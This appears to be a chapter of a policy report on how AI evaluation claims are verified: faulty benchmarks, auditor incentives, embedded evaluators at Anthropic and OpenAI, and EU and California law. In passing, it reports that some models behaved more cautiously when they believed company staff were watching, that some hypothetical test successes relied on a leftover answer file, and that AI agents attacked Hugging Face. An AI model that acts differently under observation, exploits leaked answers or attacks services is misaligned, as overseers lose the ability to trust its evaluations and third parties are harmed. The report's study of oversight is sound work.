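### When the benchmark itself is wrong

Sometimes the developer reports its score correctly, but the test is faulty. OpenAI now advises evaluators to treat broken problems as a standard risk. Its examples include wrong answers in the answer key, missing files, unreliable services and software projects whose history contains the solution.

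OpenAI found many faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. It had helped create the set in August 2024, when it had people screen the problems for fairness. In February 2026 it announced an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. At least 16% of the full benchmark had therefore been faulty for 18 months. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, because OpenAI deliberately audited problems that models often failed.

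The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Because this training raises scores while unfair tests lower them, nobody can correct the old results by adding a fixed number of points. Epoch AI labelled the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026, more than six months after the audit.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and found faults in about 30% of its 731 tasks. OpenAI has an interest in finding faults, because it can blame them for its models' failures. The audits are still valuable, but an outsider without a competing model should check which tasks OpenAI rejected.

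In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of its FrontierMath benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. The first version dated from November 2024, so some errors could have stood for 19 months. The hardest section shrank from 50 problems to 43. A new version number is a simple way to warn readers not to compare scores from different versions, as long as people quote it. Both of the o3 scores that had caused much suspicion predate the correction.

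METR corrected its figures more quickly. In March 2026, two months after publishing a new table of time horizons, it fixed a problem with them, which lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. The change is small compared with the uncertainty in a figure such as Sol's, but because it affected recent models, it also made progress look slightly slower. Re-evaluating old models, as METR did when it changed its tasks in January, helps readers more than a warning does, but a benchmark's maintainer can't always afford to repeat old tests or get access to old models.

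### Every Eval Ever and the work that software can't do

A correction on one website doesn't automatically reach others that have copied the score. Every Eval Ever, a shared database launched in February 2026, could help with this. It supplies results to the EvalEval Evaluation Cards platform, and anyone who has run a test can contribute. The EvalEval Coalition also provides a program that converts a record for display on a model's Hugging Face page, with a link back to the full record. Contributors don't have to enter the same score twice, and readers can trace where it came from.

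Contributors still have to supply information that software cannot find. The coalition asks developers for the run settings that the platform's reproducibility signal checks. It asks benchmark creators to explain what they meant to measure, how they scored it and where the test shouldn't be used. Converting these details takes little work once someone has written them down, so it makes sense to record them while running the test rather than reconstruct them months later.

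An organisation that submits results through its own Hugging Face account gets a "verified" mark. The mark helps prevent people from posting false results in a company's name, but it doesn't mean anyone has repeated the test. "Confirmed source" would be a safer label, since a casual reader could take "verified" to mean that the score is correct.

Anyone who reports an error through the coalition's feedback form must give a source. The coalition's guide also directs people to an issue tracker, a discussion page and a public roadmap, but it doesn't name anyone responsible for replying or set a deadline, both of which Dhar and colleagues wanted. The form is probably enough for a volunteer who spots a typing error, but a developer that disputes a damaging score, or a customer who thinks a flattering one is false, needs to know who will decide and when.

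## Who should verify, and who should choose and pay them?

Choosing a verifier is difficult because the people best placed to check a claim about an AI model usually have the most to gain if it is true. If a customer disputes a published score, the developer could probably settle the matter in a day, because it has the model, the logs and the staff who ran the test. A university laboratory might need weeks and could test only the version on sale, but the customer would still have good reason to prefer its answer.

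### Five tests for a verifier

A verifier is independent if it can report a bad result without losing money or future access, and without anyone losing their job. It has adequate access if it can see the evidence the claim depends on. Competence means knowing how to test the claim, and capacity means having enough people, time and computing power to finish while the answer still matters. A verifier also needs power, meaning that a bad finding has consequences, such as bad publicity or an order to withdraw the model.

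The ratings below are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Verifier | Independence | Access | Competence | Capacity | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewers | Low | Full | High | High | Can warn managers, who may ignore them |
| Non-profit evaluators | Fairly high, but they need developers' goodwill | Whatever the developer grants | High | Low | Publicity |
| Commercial evaluators | Low if the client chooses and pays | Set by contract | Varies | Can grow quickly | Publicity, if the contract allows it |
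| Government institutes | High towards developers, lower towards ministers | Mostly voluntary | High in the best ones | Medium | Advice to government |
| Academics and journalists | High | Public | Varies | Many people, little computing power | Publicity |
| Accredited auditors | Depends on who pays | Could be a condition of the audit | Checked by the accrediting body | Low at first | Can refuse to approve a claim |
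| Regulators | High unless industry captures them | Can be compulsory | Often low | Varies | Fines and orders |

Internal reviewers are essential, even though outsiders shouldn't treat their findings as final. Internal reviewers can find a fault months before anyone else sees the model, and outside reviewers depend on their work. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

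Non-profit evaluators are less short of money than they were. METR relies on individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as AISI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

Finding enough auditors is harder. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs someone to match every role on the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understands. This requirement is probably too strict for checking a single score, but it is about right for judging how a whole company manages risk.

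Academics and journalists lack inside access, but they have exposed several of the problems with published scores, and they see the model as customers do. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce told Krywko that models in one study answered more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employee. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator working inside a company might see slightly better behaviour than the public gets, so inside access can't entirely replace testing through an ordinary account.

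Government institutes don't need fees from developers, and they can work with secret information about weapons that a university couldn't hold. Regulators can force a company to hand over records if the law gives them that power, but they may need an institute or an auditor to interpret the records.

### What happens when the company picks its auditor

Alder Testing's $60,000 fee didn't depend on its findings, but Larch 3's developer still decides whether to hire Alder again. Suppose Alder hopes for three more contracts at the same price, and an alarming report would cut its chance of getting them from 90% to 40%. Reporting alarming findings honestly would then cost Alder an average of $90,000 (0.5 × $180,000).

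A regulator could try to offset this by repeating one audit in five and fining any auditor whose results didn't hold up. If a lenient report always failed the repeat, the fine would have to exceed $450,000 ($90,000 ÷ 0.2) to make leniency unprofitable. But if someone other than the developer assigned the contracts, Alder would no longer lose future work by writing an alarming report, and a much smaller fine would be enough.

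Letting developers choose their auditors can weaken audits even if every auditor is honest. Some auditors will always be more lenient than others, perhaps because they sincerely believe the risks are small. If developers keep rehiring the lenient ones, the strict ones will lose business, and the average audit will become more lenient even though no auditor has changed their standards.

### The Gujarat experiment

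The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment on factory pollution that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran in Gujarat, India, and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain factories had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as AI developers do now.

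The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 factories. They randomly selected 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers returned to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again. This is called back-checking.
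- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter (soot and dust). Independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and became more truthful only at the factories in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the auditors' incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

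The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations relative to factories under the old system, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters. If emissions were normally distributed, a cut of that size would make an average factory cleaner than about 58% of the others. The improvement was modest, but the researchers achieved it without changing the pollution limits.

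The researchers assigned factories at random, so this is much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of heart trials before and after registration. But they introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. Someone who adopted only the central pool, for example, couldn't expect the full 80%.

AI evaluators face much the same incentive, because a developer who wants a reassuring report can take its business elsewhere, just as a factory owner who wants a clean one can. Back-checking could also work for AI. A second team could read a random fifth of an evaluator's transcripts to catch scoring errors, and could sometimes repeat the whole test to find out whether the first team had tried hard enough. Reading transcripts alone would not have explained Alder's low score for Larch 3.

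Other parts carry over less well. Soot has a standard measurement method and a legal limit, but experts can honestly disagree about how to measure a model's skill at cyberattacks. An engineer can usually measure a chimney again after a few days, but a developer may have replaced the model by then. Gujarat also had enough auditors to make random assignment meaningful. The AI Evaluator Forum has only twelve members, and perhaps two or three of them could run a serious test of biological risk. The law required the factories to undergo an outside audit, while most AI developers can decline one.

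### What the US changed after Enron

US financial auditing took a different route. Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after a court convicted it of obstructing justice in the Enron case, a conviction the Supreme Court overturned in 2005. Congress responded to Enron and other scandals by passing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. The law also banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required independent directors, rather than managers, to choose the auditor. The audited company still pays the auditor, so the conflict of interest remains under PCAOB supervision, whereas the Gujarat experiment removed most of it.

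### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar supervisor for AI, a non-profit body that could hold auditors to account, for example by withdrawing their accreditation. Government would have the final say on the body's standards, but it could otherwise move as fast as private industry. A separate accreditation programme would certify auditors by level and speciality.

They would also standardise audit terms to make opinion shopping harder, and require a waiting period for people moving between AI companies and audit firms in either direction. An audit's conclusions would expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer held. To create demand for audits, governments could require them of companies that want public contracts, and make clear which AI risks insurance has to cover.

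Accreditation would help customers who can't judge an evaluator's skill themselves, but it works best when the profession already agrees on what good work looks like. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A strict scheme introduced now might lock in methods that soon become obsolete and keep out new evaluators when there are already too few. Starting with rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure would be safer, because those rules don't depend on which test is best.

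### A pooled fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The contribution would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company at the spending levels they cite ($19 billion to $100 billion), and it would rise with spending.

An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The non-profit would set minimum qualifications for assessors and assign them to a different company after a fixed period. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

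This proposal is the closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. It lacks back-checks, but the fund could easily add them. Its weakest point is who would start it. Koivula and Tlaie suggest the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. Even with independent administrators, the companies could threaten to stop contributing if they disliked the results. A company could also save money and avoid scrutiny by refusing to join, so the law would probably have to require contributions. Assessors would also need guaranteed access, because even a well-paid assessor can't do much without it.

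Anthropic seems to accept the principle. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company will pay Accenture to evaluate it but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building evaluation capacity. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, four times the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range for one company. Developers could therefore easily afford the fund, but giving up control over who receives the money would be harder.

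### Protection for researchers and staff

Independent researchers who test a public model have to try to defeat its safeguards to find out whether they work, which may break the company's terms of use. The company could then close their accounts or threaten to sue. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours, which are promises or laws that protect researchers who act in good faith. They would limit this protection to auditors who follow established good practice, so that nobody could use research as an excuse for causing real damage.

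Safe harbours take little effort to offer and would help the verifiers who depend least on developers' goodwill. But they wouldn't give researchers access to anything new, and if they are voluntary, researchers have to trust the company to keep its promise.

Employees who talk to outside evaluators may need protection too. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three people who had worked on safety. OpenAI said they had broken rules on accessing and handling sensitive company information, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC article. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni also said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators will learn less from interviews at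 OpenAI, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

### Leaving it to developers, and getting the rules wrong

The Frontier Model Forum would let developers decide when to commission outside assessments. There are decent arguments for this. A minor update doesn't need the same scrutiny as a much more capable model, and skilled testers are scarce. Every outsider with access also gives attackers another target. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents at METR itself. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

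If developers decide whether an assessment is appropriate, those with something to hide are the least likely to say it is. It makes sense to let developers choose how deep an assessment of a low-risk product should go, but much less sense to let them decide whether to assess a model that might help someone build a weapon.

Mandatory assessment can fail as well. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

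Under every proposal here, a company that has passed an official audit can use the certificate to defend itself after an accident, even if the audit never covered what went wrong. A larger fund or a stricter accreditor wouldn't prevent this. Whoever sets the rules has to decide which claims an audit must cover and require auditors to state what they did not check.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026

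On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish. Anthropic could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" the same month.

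Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was a recipe for "cultural capture", in which evaluators come to share the outlook of the people around them. Chiodo expected evaluators to make friends at staff drinks and then find it hard to criticise the company, but he also thought auditors needed access to people more than to documents. The concern about capture and the concern about access are both reasonable, but they conflict, because evaluators can't interview staff for months without getting to know them. Rotating evaluators would be a better remedy than keeping them out.

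The negotiations were difficult. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV, reports that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared trade secrets would leak. By the end of November, they had announced the following arrangements.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Right to publish |
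|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | No approval needed; METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| SecureBio with Anthropic | A narrow review of the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture with Anthropic | Early stage; more limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
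| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; staff whom OpenAI has approved for interviews | Two reports, after redaction of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | After redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models, selected internal tests and safety documents | After redaction; nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
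| Goodfire at OpenAI | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

### How far the companies have kept their promises

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators should have expertise and shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it. It has largely kept this promise with METR, which meets those conditions better than most evaluators. Accenture is a harder case because Anthropic pays it and the two have other business together. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest, where it has placed SecureBio, still need permission to publish. Readers therefore need to know an evaluator's tier to judge how independent it is.

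Six people also can't read everything a large AI company produces. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow decades of established practice. He would treat METR's findings as the results of a pilot. Suzu Labs sells security services, so Krell may favour larger audits, but his comparison is fair.

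OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. It announced its four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also has to approve each Transluce staff member who takes part. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

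The rules on talking to staff are especially restrictive. If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they could ask to speak to other employees.

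Apollo can publish what it learns in approved conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo says it can disclose when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions.

The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models could matter more. If such a model behaved like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, Transluce could tell OpenAI's board committee on safety and security, which will receive the full report, but not the public. The committee is useful because it can question managers directly, but it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so it can't replace an outside audience.

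Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than verification, because its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz cites a report by *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its findings shouldn't count as an independent check on OpenAI.

Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible partners but thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right. Some of the terms are better than the usual terms for outside testing before release. Transluce takes no payment beyond computing costs and equipment, and it will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Other evaluators should publish this too, because it makes refusals visible without revealing any secrets.

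Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A short delay is sensible for a weakness that attackers could exploit, but it needs a fixed limit. Otherwise, OpenAI could postpone an embarrassing report by continuing to work on the problem.

The new arrangements mainly give evaluators more access. Both companies still choose their evaluators, as factory owners in Gujarat chose their auditors before the experiment there, and either company could decline to renew an agreement after a damaging report.

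### Which verifier suits which claim

Academics, journalists and non-profit evaluators are usually good enough verifiers for a score on a model that is already on sale. They can rerun the test without permission, and several can do so separately, which reduces the damage if one is biased or careless. The developer should publish the settings and supply transcripts, and research grants or a pooled fund could pay for the computing power.

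A government institute, working with specialists such as SecureBio, should verify claims that a new model can't help build a weapon, because the tests involve dangerous information and must be finished before release. Public money should pay for the institute's own work. If it needs outside specialists, the institute, not the developer, should choose them.

Commercial testers could do very well at testing safeguards, provided the contract rewards them for breaking in. A tester who earns a bonus for each successful attack gains from finding flaws, which reverses the usual conflict of interest. Independent researchers with legal protection can add attacks that the paid testers didn't think of, though neither group can prove that a safeguard is unbreakable.

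Embedded evaluators are the best choice for verifying claims about what happens inside a company, such as whether staff investigate every alert. They need to stay long enough to notice when practice differs from policy. For now, non-profits that take no money from developers are the most credible candidates. Once an accreditation body exists, it could assign embedded teams from a larger pool, pay them from a common fund, and have a second team recheck some of their work.

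None of these verifiers can reliably check a company's claim that it ran no other tests if the company controls which records they see. Checking it requires the power to demand the full records, including contractors' invoices, and to punish the company for leaving any out. A regulator should therefore do the check, or an accredited auditor working with a regulator's legal powers.

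## What do laws and voluntary commitments require?

The European Union can now make developers hand over their models and records, and can fine them for supplying false information. California instead requires developers to publish reports and relies on its attorney general to sue those that don't. The promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 and at the White House in 2026 have no legal force.

Larch 3 is a useful test of these rules. Its developer published the 18% result from run A but did not disclose run B, in which the model solved 35% of the tasks with its safeguards off. A good rule would have brought run B to the attention of someone able to act on it.

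### The European Union's Model Report

Among providers of general-purpose AI models, the EU's AI Act places the strictest duties on those whose models have "systemic risk", meaning the models are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU market. Article 55, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

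The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains much of the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Signing gives a company a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, although the Code says that following it isn't conclusive evidence. According to the Commission, most of the relevant providers have signed.

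Signatories must write a Safety and Security Model Report. According to the Code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the report should include much of what the completed Larch 3 card contained, including how testers conducted and scored each evaluation, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the model compared with any human baseline. It should also include all results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and a comparison of the risks with safeguards on and with the model fully elicited. Larch 3's developer would almost certainly have to report run B.

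The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Samples help a reader understand a test, but five are too few to verify a score. In run B, three of the 60 transcripts contained successes that relied on a leftover answer file. A random sample of five transcripts would miss all three about 77% of the time. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that receives the report, can ask for more samples.

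A signatory must also explain why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. The second explanation is similar to the expiry field that most published cards lack. The signatory must normally update the report on its most capable models at least every six months and include a log of the changes.

The AI Office must receive the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, provided the company sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must give the reasons for releasing the model but can omit the evaluation results. The AI Office might therefore not see those results until three weeks after customers start using the model.

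The public gets much less. A signatory must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary gives high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and the signatory may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective. The Code doesn't require the signatory to mark what it removed. Larch 3's developer could tell the AI Office about run B and tell the public only that its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

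### When the Code requires an outside evaluator

Signatories must test a model themselves and also have qualified independent evaluators test it, with two exceptions. One is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk, and the company must have no other reason to think it is more dangerous. This exception makes sense for a small, cheap model and should rarely apply to a new flagship model.

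The other exception applies if a company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. It must then justify this in its report and account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. With so few evaluators available, companies could use this exception quite often.

The Code requires that the evaluator not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for its management. But the Code doesn't specify how much income from one client counts as financial dependence. Alder earned 22% of its income from Larch 3's developer, and a lawyer could argue either that this counts as dependence or that it doesn't. The developer also still chooses the evaluator. It has to explain its choice to the AI Office, but only in terms of the evaluator's qualifications, which are expertise, security and willingness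 to protect commercial secrets.

The Code is more specific about time. It says that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods, the same period as in AEF-1. METR had ten for Claude Opus 5.5, and SecureBio had four for GPT-6 Astra. The AI Office would have good reason to ask about those cases, but they don't prove that anyone broke the Code, because 20 days is an example and not a fixed minimum.

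Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Its glossary allows "appropriate" to mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. They match these to their three access levels, with "best practice" corresponding to AL1, or black-box access. On that reading, a company could satisfy the Code with black-box access alone.

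The Code is useful for assessing even companies that reject it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) assesses eight developers against the Code's rule on outside evaluators, including Meta, which refused to sign the Code in July 2025.

### How the EU can check a report and punish a false one

The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission, when it examines a model, to ask for the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, and for every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to turn off logging that would reveal what the examiners did. It can order this kind of access, which embedded evaluators have had to negotiate for.

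The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. In judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management and staff, and any contracts with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests. The developer can object to an expert, with reasons, but doesn't choose one. Of all the arrangements for checking AI developers, this comes closest to the assigned auditors in Gujarat, although the Commission doesn't have to assign experts at random or recheck their work.

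Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, refuses access, ignores a request for documents, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The maximum fine is 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Act mentions misleading information alongside formal requests for documents, so the penalty most clearly applies when a company lies in response to such a request. A false Model Report could also breach the underlying duty to assess risks. It is less clear what would happen to a company that sent the AI Office an accurate report and published a misleading summary.

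In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious harm. It has five years to impose a fine. This period restarts whenever the Commission takes an investigative step, but the total normally cannot exceed ten years.

Once formal proceedings have begun, the Commission can make a company justify its confidentiality claims document by document and briefly describe each redacted passage. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. This is a sensible way to discourage unfounded claims, and the Code could have included a similar rule for public summaries.

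In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it may use these formal powers where discussions are not enough. Starting with discussions is reasonable when the methods are new and the AI Office needs the companies' cooperation. But outsiders can't tell whether the office asks hard questions in those meetings. The EU has created a forum that can question and punish developers, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, but the public has little means of judging how well it does its job.

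### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires public reports where the EU requires disclosure to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*.

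Every "frontier developer", meaning one that trains models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the minimum contents: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions. None of these is a test result, so a smaller frontier developer could comply with the law without publishing any evaluations.

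Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize in the report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement. A system card or model card can serve as the report, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

Even if Larch 3's developer were large enough for the fuller duties to apply, it might still avoid mentioning run B. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The developer could argue that breaking into a small company's network would fall far below that threshold. If it did include the test, it would need to publish only a summary, and the law doesn't require the summary to disclose the token budget, elicitation or number of attempts.

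California's rules on redactions are better than the Code's because readers at least learn that something is missing, and investigators can later find out what it was. A developer may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

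The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also forbids large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. If a large developer publishes nothing or makes a forbidden statement, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes, so the bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry it more than the fine.

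Nobody routinely checks whether the reports are true. An early version of the bill was amended to require annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly committee's analysis. The audits would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left them out. The law does protect employees who report serious dangers, and an employee who knew about run B is probably the attorney general's best chance of learning about it.

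Supporters and critics agree that *California SB 53* (2025) is modest. In it, the legislature finds that safety "will depend in part" on developers taking due care, and that smaller companies' models may need further legislation. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing advanced AI and found only partial or vague alignment. A transparency law needn't satisfy every principle of good governance, but the analysis rightly questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

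SB 53 covers catastrophic risk from models that large developers use internally, such as the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Launch-day cards miss this risk. The developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of it. The public doesn't get these summaries, and a company that never assessed the risk would have little to send.

### Other state measures

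New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text follows SB 53 closely but allows higher penalties for repeat offenders. According to Governor Kathy Hochul's office, large developers that make false statements or fail to report face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

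Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, two years before they would have begun under California's abandoned plan. Annual audits are suitable for checking claims about a company's processes, such as whether staff investigate alerts. But they are too slow to protect buyers from a misleading score, since a developer may release several models between audits.

California legislators have also proposed rules for the organisations that check AI developers. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over harm. Developers would then have a strong reason to accept inspection, but also a reason to seek out the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, as introduced the same year, would set up a state register of AI auditors and let the public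 report auditors' misconduct. A register would help a customer find out whether Alder had a history of complaints, but Alder would still depend on the developer for its next contract.

### Promises without penalties

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would assess severe risks and when they would consider those risks intolerable. They also promised to be open about how they did this, except where openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They agreed to explain how outsiders were involved, "if at all", so a company could keep that promise by saying that no outsiders were involved.

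The best measurements of whether companies keep such promises concern an earlier set, made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided those promises into 30 indicators, including internal and external testing and the publication of safety evaluations. They looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had kept its promises.

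The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average was 17% for protecting model weights from theft, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

A company that scored zero on a promise may still have kept it. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed about themselves, and the companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting. Companies also have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail, and some signatories develop few models of their own. The low scores mostly show that outsiders couldn't confirm that the promises were kept, which is a serious failing in itself because the promises were supposed to earn public trust.

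On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The external auditor improves on the 2023 promises, which had no monitoring mechanism. But the Accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so no court can punish a signatory for hiring a lenient auditor or ignoring a strict one.

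Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, tailored to each company and publicly verifiable. For example, each company could report after six months on what it had done to keep each promise. For the Accord, that would mean reports by the end of March 2027. Readers could then at least find out who the auditors were, who paid them and what they were allowed to see.

### What 21 frameworks left out

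Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, policies and other frameworks for the audit cards paper and concluded that most gave little guidance on how to report an evaluation. They checked whether each one required or recommended reporting the evaluation's justifications, assumptions and limits, and the six kinds of context on an audit card. Only eight covered integrity, such as how the auditors were chosen and paid, and only two covered the auditors' access and resources.

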